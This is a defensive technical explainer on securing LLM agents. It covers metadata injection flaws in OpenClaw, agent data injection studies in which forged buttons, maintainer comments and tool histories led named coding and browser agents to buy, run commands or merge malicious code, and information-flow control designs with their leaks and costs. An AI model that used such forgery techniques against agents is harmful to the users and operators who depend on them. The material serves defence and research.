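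In LangChain, a tool call can run even though a reviewer rejected it, if the approval rule changed while the call was waiting. The middleware uses the `when` function to decide whether a call needs approval, and evaluates it again after the reviewer answers. If the result is now false, the middleware ignores the answer and runs the tool. Suppose refunds above 100 euros need approval and the assistant proposes a refund of 180 euros. While the request is waiting, someone raises the threshold to 200. The manager rejects the refund, but the function now returns false, so the tool issues it anyway. LangChain warns developers that the function must return the same result for the same call. To ensure that, the runtime can store the threshold with the pending request and use the stored value when the agent resumes.

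## Metadata inside the model's prompt

The refund check in the previous section reads the operator's records, so misleading the model can't change the result. But the model still needs some metadata to do its work, such as which email came from the guest, what each button on a web page does, and which tools it has already called. The runtime writes all of this into the prompt, alongside text from strangers.

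Putting metadata in the model's prompt can go wrong in two ways. The runtime can put a stranger's text in a part of the prompt reserved for the operator, or the model can treat a stranger's text as metadata that the runtime wrote.

### Untrusted metadata in a trusted position

Developers send a model its prompt as a series of messages, each with a role. The system message (or system prompt) holds the operator's instructions, user messages hold requests, and tool messages hold the results of tool calls. Model providers train their models to give the system message the most weight.

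Slack channels have a topic and a description that people in the workspace can edit. Before release 2026.2.3, OpenClaw could copy this text into the system prompt when its Slack integration was on, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-24764* (2026). Someone who edited a topic could then add text to the part of the prompt meant for the operator's instructions.

The record rates the flaw 3.7 out of 10, or low, although its title mentions remote code execution. The score is based on the assumption that the attack is difficult, requires an account and user action, and does limited damage. But the damage depends on the agent's tools. GCVE's *GHSA-782P-5FR5-7FJ8* (2026) warns that if the agent can run tools, a successful injection could trigger unintended calls or expose data. An operator whose agent has a command shell should take the flaw more seriously than the score suggests.

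Four other OpenClaw advisories from 2026 describe similar mistakes:

- OpenClaw put the path of its working folder in the system prompt, so a folder name containing line breaks or invisible characters could disrupt the prompt's structure. OSV's *GHSA-2qj5-gwg2-xwc4* (2026) rates this 8.6.
- The wake-up requests mentioned earlier entered the system part of the prompt. OSV's *GHSA-jf56-mccx-5f3f* (2026) rates this 8.5.
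- OpenClaw queued the names of hooks, which let outside programs notify the agent, as trusted system events. OSV's *CVE-2026-43534* (2026) rates this 9.3, or critical.
- Output from some scheduled runs reached the main session without the setting `trusted: false`, so OpenClaw presented it as a trusted system event. GitLab's *GHSA-57r2-h2wj-g887* (2026) calls this low severity in its text but lists a score of 5.3, or medium.

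The scores range from 3.7 to 9.3 partly because the raters used two versions of the scoring system and made different assumptions about the attacker and the damage. The scores are a poor guide to the risk a given operator faces.

The fixes also differ in strength. OpenClaw now strips control characters and line separators from the folder path, so a folder name can no longer start a new line in the prompt, but a name that reads as an ordinary sentence of instructions would still get through. For the hooks, according to Corgea's *Agent hook events could enqueue trusted system events from unsanitized external input*, OpenClaw cleans the names and also marks the events as untrusted. The untrusted label is the more dependable part of that fix because it doesn't require anyone to predict which text is dangerous.

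The scheduled-run flaw repeats the mistake OpenClaw made with `senderIsOwner`, where a missing value counted as trusted. A developer can avoid it by making the label mandatory and putting only operator text and values from fixed lists in the system message. For the hotel assistant, the developer could state there that a request came from Slack and concerns the Harbour. Channel topics, display names and email subjects belong in a lower-ranked message that marks them as untrusted.

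### Text that the model mistakes for metadata

Putting the guest's email in the right place does not determine how the model will read it. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) divide the data an agent collects into a trusted part, D_T, and an untrusted part, D_U. D_T is what the tool or the agent generates by its own logic, such as the sender's address that a mail service records or the name of the tool that ran. D_U is what an attacker can write, such as an email's subject and body. A single tool result usually contains both.

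Let I be the instructions from the operator and the user, and D_A the text that an attacker adds to D_U. In instruction injection, the familiar kind of indirect prompt injection, the model behaves almost as if the attacker's text were part of the instructions:

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ∥ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ∥ D_A, (D_T, D_U)).

In agent data injection, the model behaves almost as if that text were part of the trusted data:

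LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ∥ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ∥ D_A, D_U)).

Suppose the manager tells the assistant to refund any deposit that the regional director has approved by email. In an instruction injection, an attacker would put a command to send money in a guest's email. In an agent data injection, the attacker would instead make part of the guest's email look like a separate email from the director approving the refund. The assistant would still be following the manager's instruction, and a filter that looks for commands might find none in the guest's email.

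Escaping keeps ordinary software from mistaking text in an email body for a separate record. When a tool writes an email in JSON, a common text format for structured data, it puts a backslash before each quotation mark in the body, and a JSON parser always treats the marked character as plain text. A model doesn't process text by that fixed rule, so text that looks like a record can influence it as a record would, with or without the backslash.

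Choi and colleagues tested this by varying the delimiters, the characters that separate one field or record from the next. The attack succeeded against GPT-5.2 in 41.8% of cases with escaped quotation marks, 38.8% with dollar signs instead of quotation marks, and 35.8% with parentheses instead of braces, though no JSON parser would accept the last two. The overall structure mattered more than the delimiters. Across the six models tested, complete fake records succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases, compared with 11.8% to 20.0% for loose fake fields.

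### Forged buttons, authors and tool results

Choi and colleagues demonstrated the attack on real agents with three kinds of metadata.

A web agent gives the model a summary of a page in which each button has an identifier, and keeps a private map from identifiers to the real buttons. Choi and colleagues posted a product review containing a fake entry for a harmless button, with the identifier of the real purchase button. When a user asked for a summary of the reviews, the model chose to click the harmless button, so the agent clicked the purchase button instead. The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser, all of which numbered elements in a predictable order.

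**Author identity.** A developer asks a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer suggested in a discussion. A stranger's comment in that discussion contains text that looks like a separate comment by the maintainer, and the agent runs the command in it. This attack worked on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI.

**Tool history.** A developer asks a coding agent to review a proposed code change and merge it if it looks good. The attacker's description of the change includes a fake record of the agent fetching the code, with harmless code as the result. The agent reviews the harmless code and merges the real, malicious code. The same three coding agents were vulnerable to this attack.

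In each case, the software still had the correct facts, and only the model's reading was wrong. The map pointed to the right buttons, GitHub had a record of who wrote the comment, and the agent program had no record of fetching the code. Asking the user to confirm did not reliably help, because Claude Code's request repeated the false claim that a maintainer had suggested the command.

The attacker must know how the agent formats its data, but can often learn this from open-source code or from the output of their own copy of the agent. For formats that exist only on a provider's servers, Choi and colleagues had to trick the model into outputting them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports.

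To measure how often models make this mistake, Choi and colleagues gave six of them 157 test cases with questions such as who wrote the first comment. An attack succeeded if the model's answer contained the attacker's data:

| Model | JSON data | Web page data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
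| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

In the web tests, the attacker could use the real delimiters because the web agents do not escape them. The OpenAI and Anthropic model versions date from August to December 2025, so newer models may do better.

### Defences against agent data injection

Choi and colleagues then tested defences on complete agents running GPT-5.2 in a simulated workplace with email, Slack, banking and travel tools. They used 108 agent data injections and 935 existing instruction injections. No defence let more than 0.7% of the instruction injections succeed. The results for agent data injection were very different:

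| Defence and program tested | How it works | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Model hardening alone | The provider trains the model to separate instructions from data | 49.1% |
| Input guardrail (Llama Prompt Guard 2) | A classifier looks for injected instructions in incoming text | 50.0% |
| Output guardrail (AlignmentCheck) | A second model checks that each action fits the user's request | 45.4% |
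| Planning first (IsolateGPT) | The agent plans its steps before it reads outside text | 40.7% |
| Randomized identifiers | The runtime adds an unpredictable code to field names | 28.7% |
| Two models (CaMeL without policies) | One model reads untrusted text and another chooses the tools | 25.0% |
| Data-flow tracking (CaMeL, normal) | The runtime tracks where values came from and limits their use | 23.1% |
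| Agent sandboxing (Progent) | Rules limit the tools and arguments the agent may use | 22.2% |
| Data-flow tracking (CaMeL, strict) | The same, but also tracking indirect influence | 0% |

Each attack accounts for about 0.9 percentage points, so only three attacks separate 22.2% from 25.0%, and the order of those defences means little.

The comparison shows that resistance to known instruction attacks did not carry over to forged data. The near-zero rate for instruction injection does not show that models have solved that problem, because the 935 attacks came from an existing benchmark. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* cites published success rates above 80% against state-of-the-art defences once human attackers adapt to them.

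The input guardrail flagged none of the 108 forgeries, though it caught 326 of the 935 instruction injections. The output guardrail allowed 94 of the forgeries and referred the other 14 to a person. Its stated reason was correct for only one of those 14, so a reviewer would have had little help spotting the other 13. The output guardrail did badly because the forged data leads to an action that fits the user's request.

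If an agent plans first, its plan can specify that it will read the discussion and then apply the maintainer's fix, but the fix itself still comes from the discussion. A plan with exact arguments would block more attacks, but the agent couldn't use anything it learned along the way. Using two models keeps the attacker's text away from the model that picks the tools, but the model that reads the text can still return the wrong sender's name.

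**Sandboxing and data-flow tracking.** Progent is more like the per-call checks in the previous section than an operating-system sandbox. It stopped attacks when a rule restricted the forged argument. Choi and colleagues describe it as using a separate model for its policies, so the 22.2% figure is little evidence of how well rules written by hand would work.

Strict data-flow tracking stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without any added defence. In normal mode, a bug in CaMeL dropped the labels from some values, which let untrusted data through.

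**Randomized identifiers.** In the tests on models alone, the researchers added six random characters to each JSON field name and told the model to trust only fields with that ending. The attack success rate on JSON fell to at most 3.0%. If the runtime draws the characters from lower-case letters and digits, there are 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, possible endings. On web pages, where a random code replaced each element's number, the attack success rate fell to zero unless the attacker had the right code, in which case it was between 60% and 100%. The runtime therefore needs to generate new codes for each page and keep them secret from whoever writes the page. ChatGPT Atlas already used random element identifiers and resisted the purchase-button attack.

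Oddly, knowing the code hardly helped the attacker with JSON, where success stayed at or below 3.0%. The added instruction may have helped prevent attacks there, or the unusual field names may have made the model attend more closely to the input, but the study tested neither explanation.

In the test on complete agents, randomization had little effect on ordinary tasks, and the agent still completed 83.3% of them. Most of the 28.7% of attacks that succeeded added a fake item to a list that the agent processed as a whole. For example, an agent adding up a list of payments may include a fake one even though its field names have the wrong code. An operator can avoid this error by having ordinary software calculate the total.

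Sanitization removes quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted fields. Choi and colleagues tested it only on standalone models, where it lowered attack success to 0%–3.0% on JSON and 0%–26.7% on web pages. It also damaged web addresses and file paths that the model needed. Accuracy without any attack fell from 81.2%–84.8% to 67.9%–72.3% on JSON, and from at least 97.8% to 67.2%–80.6% on web pages.

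Sanitization works better when the target is ordinary software. Some self-hosted model servers treat certain character sequences as the start of a new message, even inside an email, so a stranger could use one to forge a system message. OpenClaw strips the common sequences from outside text. The software that splits text into tokens matches exact sequences, so removing them prevents this forgery without damaging much else. According to OpenClaw's documentation, this does not replace allowlists, approvals or sandboxing.

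### Training models to rank their sources

Providers also train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources to obey when instructions conflict. Wallace and colleagues introduced it in 2024, with system messages above user messages and user messages above tool results. OpenAI later added a level for application developers between the system and the user.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Let B₀ be all possible responses, and Cᵢ the responses that satisfy the instructions of the source ranked i. Starting from the top,

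Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that set is not empty, and Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

A lower-ranked source can thus only narrow the set of acceptable responses, much as caller metadata may only narrow permissions. A runtime can apply such a rule exactly, but a trained model only approximates it.

The best argument for the training is that it influences choices no authorization check can control, such as what a reply says. A model that ignores commands in emails is less likely to put private information in its replies. The training also protects agents whose developers never added checks.

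Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini against another model that wrote conflicting low-ranked messages and revised them after seeing the results. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and on an internal prompt injection test it rose from 44% to 100%. The model did modestly worse in ordinary use, beating OpenAI's older o1 in 66% of chat comparisons, down from 71%.

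The perfect score came from a fixed set of attacks. Guo and colleagues also recruited 127 people, offered them bounties and let them refine their attacks. These participants broke the original model on 36.2% of tasks and the trained one on 11.7%, after an average of about 52 attempts per task. A second check on the model's output reduced the latter rate to 7.1%. When the researchers trained another model to attack the improved one, the attacking model's success rate kept climbing. An attacker who can send a hotel many emails could also try repeatedly.

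Forged metadata is a harder problem for the hierarchy because it does not have to conflict with any instruction. The manager asks for refunds that the director approved, and the imitation email contains a fake approval, so a model that ranks its sources perfectly can still issue the refund. The ranks are also too coarse to separate the sender's address, which comes from the mail service, from the body, which comes from the guest, because both arrive in one tool message at one level. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that models learn fewer than five fixed levels, and it is unclear whether they can generalize to more.

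Models may also trust tool results too much. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) reports some cases in which the hierarchy was inverted, and speculates that this is because tools are usually a source of truth in training. Search results are often more accurate than the user, so learning to trust tools is useful, but it also makes the model easier to manipulate for anyone who can write a search result.

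The hierarchy also depends on correct role labels. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a runtime can turn text from a tool into a user message when it rebuilds the prompt. The model then follows the attacker's instructions while still respecting the hierarchy as labeled.

### No authorization may rest on the model's reading

The working rule is that the model may read metadata, but no authorization may depend on how it reads it. When a decision needs a fact that also appears in the prompt, the runtime should get that fact from the original record:

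```
# Before: the model reports who approved the refund
issue_refund(booking, amount, approved_by):
    refuse unless approved_by == "regional director"

# After: the runtime looks up the approval
issue_refund(booking, amount):
    approval = approvals.find(booking, policy.hotel)   # written under the director's login
    refuse unless approval exists and amount <= approval.amount
```

These lines add to the checks on the booking and account from the previous section. An imitation email can still cause the model to propose the refund, but it cannot create an approval record.

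The same method works for the attacks on web and coding agents. Before a click, the runtime can look up the real element and apply its purchase rules to it, regardless of how the model described the button. If the user wants only a maintainer's fix, the tool can take a comment's identifier, fetch the author from GitHub and compare the command with the comment's text. Before a merge, the runtime can check its own log to see whether the agent fetched the code. The log cannot show that the model judged the code well, so an important merge still needs a separate review.

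A permission system can also be part of the conversation. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) gives the example of a system message that tells the assistant to follow an authenticated permission checker. A document in a tool result that merely claims to contain the checker's decision does not have that authority. A model could confuse the two, so the runtime should apply the checker's decision itself and let the model read it only to explain the outcome to the user.

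GitLab notes that the wrong label in OpenClaw's scheduled-run flaw could strengthen a prompt injection but did not directly bypass authentication, tool rules or the sandbox. The flaw shows the benefit of keeping these controls separate from the label.

The rule does not protect a person who relies on the model's answer. If the manager asks the assistant who approved a refund and then pays it herself, the runtime has no tool call to check. Choi and colleagues also got ChatGPT and Claude to name the wrong sender of an email, so the assistant's screen should show the sender recorded by the mail service beside the model's answer.

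## Tracking where data came from

Suppose the manager writes, "Pay the laundry's invoice. It came by email this morning." The refund check worked because the booking records show which account paid the deposit. But the laundry is a new supplier, so the only account number the hotel has for it is the one in the email.

The runtime can track where that number came from by attaching a provenance label to each piece of data. The label records the data's source and how far the operator trusts it. It is stored beside the value in the runtime's memory, outside the prompt, so text in an email can't change it. When the model proposes a call, the runtime checks the labels on the arguments to decide whether to allow it. Computer scientists have studied this technique, called information-flow control, since the 1970s.

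### Two labels and the rule for combining them

An integrity label records whether an untrusted party could have influenced a value. A confidentiality label records who may read it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use T (trusted) and U (untrusted) for integrity, and a set of permitted readers for confidentiality. If the runtime derives z from x and y, then

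integrity(z) = T if x and y are both T, and U otherwise,

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

The result is as untrusted as its least trusted input, and only people allowed to read every input can read it. For example, suppose the manager and a guest can read the guest's email, and the manager and the accountant can read the Harbour's payroll. A summary of both is untrusted, and only the manager can read it.

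Tracking where data came from applies the least-trusted-writer rule from the inventory to each value as the agent runs. By default, the runtime treats a model's output as derived from everything in its prompt, because it can't tell precisely which parts influenced the answer.

Costa and colleagues describe two policies that use these labels. The first lets a consequential call, such as a payment, run only if the decision to make it and its arguments are trusted. An operator can relax this for arguments that do little harm. The second lets a tool send data out only if every recipient is among the data's permitted readers. On its own, the second policy does not stop prompt injection. A guest's email could still cause the assistant to send a message, but the message could not include the payroll.

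### The laundry's invoice, step by step

The assistant's plan for the invoice might look like this:

```
mail    = find_invoice_email("laundry")    # body: untrusted
account = extract(mail.body, "account")    # untrusted
amount  = extract(mail.body, "total")      # untrusted
pay_supplier(account, amount)              # denied
```

1. The runtime labels the manager's request as trusted. The model writes the plan before it reads any mail, so the decision to call `pay_supplier` is trusted too.
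2. The mail tool returns the email, and the runtime labels its body untrusted because someone outside the hotel wrote it.
3. A second model, which has no tools, extracts the account number. The number inherits the body's label.
4. The policy for `pay_supplier` requires a trusted account, so the runtime denies the call.

The runtime denies the call even though the plan did what the manager asked. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) uses a similar invoice to show that an attacker who supplies the account can compromise a payment even when every planned step is correct.

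The runtime would deny the payment even if the invoice were honest, because the label records where the account number came from, not whether it is correct. To pay the laundry, the manager could confirm the account by phone and enter it in a supplier register, which the plan would then read instead of the email. The amount could remain untrusted if the policy capped it.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

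The simplest version of this system uses one model and one label for the whole conversation. Once the assistant opens an email, the conversation becomes untrusted, and so does everything the model writes afterwards. The runtime then refuses every consequential call for the rest of the task, even one that the manager fully specified.

Costa and colleagues measured this label spread on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 workplace, banking, travel and Slack tasks, plus injected attacks. When they enforced their policies on an ordinary agent running GPT-4o, task completion fell from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking and from 93.3% to 20.0% in Slack.

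CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), limits the spread by dividing the work between two models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, a privileged model sees only the trusted request and writes the plan as restricted Python code. An attacker's text therefore cannot add a step to the plan. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted text. CaMeL's interpreter runs the code and records the sources and permitted readers of every value. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy function that can refuse the call.

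CaMeL's fixed plan does not protect the arguments of its tool calls. Ji, Wu and colleagues tested CaMeL in a simulated smart home in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026). The owner asked it to give their daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. Text added to that message substituted the attacker's ID, and CaMeL gave the attacker access without changing the order of the tool calls. A policy that required a trusted ID would have stopped this, but it would also have rejected the daughter's real ID.

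FIDES, by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, keeps a planner that chooses one step at a time. When a tool returns data less trusted than the conversation, the runtime stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass `#read_emails_0` to another tool without seeing the email. If it needs the contents, it has two options:

- `inspect` reveals the contents and lowers the label of the whole conversation.
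- `query_llm` sends the contents to a quarantined model and stores the answer in a new variable with the same low trust.

FIDES can also apply different rules to different arguments. A messaging tool might require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted message, so the assistant could send the manager a summary of a guest's email. The guest could still manipulate the summary, for example by getting the quarantined model to leave it empty.

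### Labeling tools instead of values

SEAgent, by Ji and colleagues, labels tools, agents and databases instead of individual values. It uses mandatory access control, in which the system enforces central rules on every agent. The runtime builds a graph of how information passes between components and checks it for forbidden paths. One rule denies any path from an external tool with unverified output to a tool that can make a moderately or highly sensitive change. In the invoice example, the path runs from the mail tool through the assistant to `pay_supplier`, so SEAgent would deny the payment.

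This approach does not need a special planner and also works when several agents cooperate. In one test case, a malicious search agent asked a trusted agent to unlock a door. SEAgent found the path from the unverified agent to the lock and blocked the call.

The drawback is that a path does not show which values the agent used. If the assistant read a guest's email and then tried to refund the account in the booking records, the same rule would deny the refund, even though the account did not come from the email.

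SEAgent also allows any action that no rule matches, so a forgotten rule leaves a gap. A misspelled rule could do the same, and one rule printed in the paper has `integrality` instead of the attribute name `integrity`. An operator who adopts this design should deny unmatched actions by default for consequential tools.

### Labels that outlast a request

Many agents save results for later. On Monday, the manager might ask the assistant to find the laundry's invoice and save the details, then on Tuesday ask the assistant to pay it. If the runtime saved the account number without its label, it would treat the number on Tuesday as the assistant's own data.

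SPA, by Girrens and Wang, stores each result's value, label and description separately. Tuesday's planner receives only the description, which includes the data format and the purpose that Monday's planner wrote before any tool ran. If the new plan retrieves the account number, it also retrieves the number's original label, and the check blocks the payment.

SPA also checks the whole plan before running any tool. The planner must write the plan in a small language with six kinds of step and no arithmetic or free-form code, so the checker can trace every value from its source to its use. If the check fails, SPA ends the request instead of asking the planner to try again.

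An optional mode hides the real tools' descriptions from the planner, in case a developer has put instructions in them. The planner then invents the tools it needs, and SPA looks for real ones that match. In this mode, about three quarters of the test runs failed because SPA could not find a match.

### What the policies cost

This table compares results with the label policies off and on:

| Design | Benchmark | Successful attacks, off → on | Ordinary tasks completed, off → on |
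|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, banking only | 1 of 240 → 0 of 231 | 66.7% → 37.5% |
| FIDES | AgentDojo | 21 → 0 | 60.6% → 50.0% |
| SPA | AgentDojo | 0.4% → 0.0% | 53.0% → 29.0% |
| SPA | AgentDojo-MQ, which splits each task into several requests | 0.3% → 0.2% | 62.5% → 35.3% |
| SEAgent | AgentDojo for attacks, API-Bank for tasks | 39.1% → 0% | 73.0% → 68.3% |

The rows cannot be ranked against each other because the models and tasks differ. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) produced the CaMeL figures in *The LLMbda Calculus* by rerunning CaMeL with GPT-5.2. They built a competing design and did not complete every attack run. The FIDES results are for GPT-4o, and the completion rates are averages across its four published task groups. SPA used gpt-5.4-nano. For SEAgent, "off" means an ordinary agent with no defences.

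Some of AgentDojo's automatic scores also required judgement. It counted three successful attacks on FIDES with its policies on, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and found that none was a real policy violation. In the multi-request test, it also counted two attacks on SPA as successful, although SPA had rejected the plans.

For CaMeL and SPA, separating the planner from untrusted text stopped nearly every attack before any policy applied. Adding the policies stopped only a few more attacks and cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. The policies made little difference because most of the attacks tried to add an action, which a fixed plan already prevents. Garby and colleagues found that 97 of the 144 banking attack cases needed a tool call or file read that would never appear in the user's plan. An attack that forges data, like those tested by Choi and colleagues, can succeed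 without adding any action. An agent that makes payments therefore needs the policies more than AgentDojo's results suggest.

SEAgent's small loss is hard to interpret because Ji and colleagues tested attacks and ordinary tasks on different benchmarks. The loss doesn't show how many AgentDojo tasks the rules would block. Their multi-agent test of ordinary tasks doesn't show this either, because it ran without labels or policy enforcement.

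The burden depends mainly on how often the planner has to read untrusted text before it can choose the next step. Costa and colleagues found that the planner had to do this in 5% of workplace tasks and 43.8% of banking tasks. An operator can sort a sample of real requests the same way before choosing a design.

The comparison changes if the alternative is an agent that asks a person before every consequential call. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measured how many AgentDojo tasks agents could complete without human approval. With o3-mini, the ordinary agent completed 24.3%, FIDES completed 50.1%, and Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the labels and policies, completed 59.1%.

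With o4-mini and no limit on approvals, Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% against 75.7%) but needed about half as many approvals (19.2 against 36.8 across the benchmark). These figures are based on the assumption that the person approves every legitimate request and rejects every attack.

### Deciding when to trust data again

If labels could only become more restrictive, the assistant could never use the laundry's account number. Someone has to be able to raise a value's integrity (endorsement) or widen its set of readers (declassification).

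Prudentia can ask the user to endorse data. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten tasks, each needing a consequential tool call. The user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls, but then vouches for the whole email, including any line an attacker added. For a payment, it would be safer to show the manager where the account number came from and ask her to endorse only that number. Kolluri and colleagues left out declassification because whether to share private data depends on the situation, so Prudentia asks the user about each call instead.

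Garby and colleagues built Randori, an agent whose model writes endorsements into its plan before it sees any outside data. The agent completed 75.0% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs across three models. Removing endorsements lowered task completion with Qwen3.7-plus from 75.0% to 62.5%.

In both successful attacks, the user told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The user had in effect asked the agent to trust the file, so no label could distinguish the real payment from the false one.

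Letting the planner endorse data also conflicts with the rule that no part of the policy may come from model output. An attacker's email arrives too late to influence the endorsement, but the planner could still mistakenly waive a check the operator wanted. The operator can reduce this risk by listing values the planner may never endorse, such as payment accounts.

FIDES offers a narrower exception for answers in a restricted format. A yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model carries at most one bit, and a choice from k options carries at most log₂ k bits, too little to contain a new instruction. A policy may therefore let the planner act on such an answer even though it came from untrusted text. This is reasonable for "Does this email ask for a meeting?" but dangerous for "Did the director approve this refund?", because an attacker could trigger the refund by causing a false "yes".

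Costa and colleagues also say that a system might trust a document after a prompt-injection classifier finds no attack in it, but warn that relying on such classifiers can weaken the guarantees. Ordinary code that compares the value with a trusted record is more dependable. If the account in the email matches the supplier register, the runtime can use the register's copy and leave the email's label unchanged.

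### Leaks through branches and retries

Labels follow values, but a program can also reveal a secret through the branches it takes. Garby and colleagues describe a leak of this kind in CaMeL, based on a classic example. Here is a version for the hotel, in which the secret is whether a guest owes more than 1,000 euros:

```
small = True
large = True
if guest.debt > 1000:  small = False
if small:              large = False
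if large:              send_email(outsider, "large debt")
```

If the debt is large, the third line changes `small` and marks it secret. The program then skips the change to `large`, which remains true and keeps its public label, so the policy allows the email. If the debt is small, `large` becomes false and the program sends no email. The outsider learns the secret from whether an email arrives. CaMeL doesn't prevent this leak because it updates a variable's label only on the branch the program takes. An outsider can't directly write this code into the plan, so the danger is probably smaller than the example suggests.

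Retries can leak information too. If a policy refuses a call only when a secret has a certain value, the refusal reveals one bit. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary retry loop that does not track labels, so repeated runs could reveal the whole secret. A six-digit door code, about 20 bits, could leak in 20 runs. SPA avoids this loop by ending the request after a refusal. Randori's planner corrects its code in a practice environment with artificial data, then runs it on real data.

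SPA also applies a condition's label to every step in both branches. If a plan says to issue a refund when an email confirms a cancellation, the refund inherits the email's low integrity, and SPA rejects the plan even if the account and amount are trusted. This closes the leak but is one reason SPA blocks some legitimate tasks. For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues chose a weaker guarantee in FIDES, which stops direct flows of a secret but does not prevent someone from inferring part of it from the sequence of tool calls. They argue that full protection would forbid almost any publicly visible action after the agent reads a secret.

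Other influences are harder to follow because they pass through the model's reasoning or turn up much later. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tests for these with 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. FIDES-style tracking scored 0.522 on F1, and NeuroTaint, the system the paper introduces, scored 0.928. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed flows and false alarms. The benchmark was made for the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint targets. NeuroTaint also analyses a run afterwards, so it can help an investigator but does not block a call.

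### Labels that start out wrong

All these designs depend on someone assigning the first label correctly. In their main tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. That gives a clean test of the enforcement, but a real operator doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

A label can mark data as trusted even when an outsider controls it. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to change a password if there is a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the untrusted description of a transaction but treated the amounts and dates as trusted, although anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount as well as the description. The agent saw a large amount, judged it suspicious and changed the password, which the policy allowed.

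Ji and colleagues' benchmarks lacked the details needed to label tools directly, so they had a model propose labels and people check them. In real systems, they recommend that developers or service providers label the tools. SEAgent's two false alarms occurred when an agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labeling Wikipedia as trusted, but the public can edit it, so it should stay untrusted under the least-trusted-writer rule. An operator could instead write a narrow exception for appointments whose details come from the user.

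A correct label can also disappear while the program runs. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL treated an untrusted value as trusted after a plan inserted it into longer text. Developers should test every operation that copies or combines values, because if one drops labels, the system may trust an account number supplied by a stranger.

The same loss can occur between agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that when each agent runs its own copy of CaMeL, one agent can put a value from a tool into the written instruction it sends to another. The paper's design, Multi-CaMeL, passes such values separately from the instruction, with their labels attached. Its evaluation used a trivial security policy, so it did not measure how many attacks those labels would stop or how many legitimate tasks they would block.

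## Passing a user's authority between agents and services

When one agent calls another, the user's authority has to travel with the request, just as the labels on data do. Suppose the hotel group splits its assistant in two. A booking assistant talks to the manager and hands refunds to a finance agent, which calls the group's records service, where bookings, guest lists and payroll are stored. The request now makes three hops:

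manager → booking assistant → finance agent → records service

The booking assistant's runtime verifies the manager at the first hop, as described earlier, but her identity can still get lost at the next two.

**A service account replaces the user.** The finance agent logs in to the records service with its own credential, so the records service can identify only the finance agent. If the manager asks for a refund at a fourth hotel, the Garden, the records service allows it because the finance agent may issue refunds there. This is an example of Hardy's confused deputy problem, with another program in between.

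**A field names the user.** The booking assistant writes `on_behalf_of: manager` in its message, and the finance agent applies the manager's permissions. Anyone who can send the finance agent a message can write that field, and a guest's email can prompt the booking assistant's model to write it too. Changing the value to `regional-director` would grant the director's permissions.

### Three rules for combining permissions

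The records service could decide what to allow from the rights of the last caller, the rights of the original user, or the intersection of everyone's rights. The results differ:

| Party or rule | Refunds | Guest lists | Payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Her three hotels | Her three hotels | Her three hotels |
| Booking assistant | All four hotels | All four hotels | None |
| Finance agent | All four hotels | None | All four hotels |
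| *Last caller's rights* | All four hotels | None | All four hotels |
| *Original user's rights* | Her three hotels | Her three hotels | Her three hotels |
| *Intersection* | Her three hotels | None | None |

Using the last caller's rights gives the manager access to the Garden. Using the original user's rights prevents that, but it lets an injected instruction in the booking assistant request the Harbour's payroll through the finance agent, although the operator never gave the booking assistant access to payroll. The intersection blocks both. If P(x) is the set of actions that x may take and S is the session's scope, then

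effective authority = P(manager) ∩ P(booking assistant) ∩ P(finance agent) ∩ S.

With the session restricted to the Harbour, only refunds at the Harbour remain.

The intersection can also block legitimate work. If a translation agent with no refund rights sits in the middle of the chain, the intersection is empty, so the operator has to let that agent pass on a permission it never uses. Calls that the operator has listed as exceptions, such as writing to an audit log, should run separately under the agent's own identity.

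### Exchanging one token for another

OAuth is the family of standards that many login services follow when they issue access tokens. One of them, RFC 8693, lets a service exchange a token it has received for a token suited to the next hop. For the refund, the exchange works like this:

1. The manager's browser sends the booking assistant a token that names her as the subject and the booking assistant as the audience.
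2. The booking assistant sends the login service that token (the subject token) and one that proves its own identity (the actor token). It asks for permission to request a Harbour refund from the finance agent.
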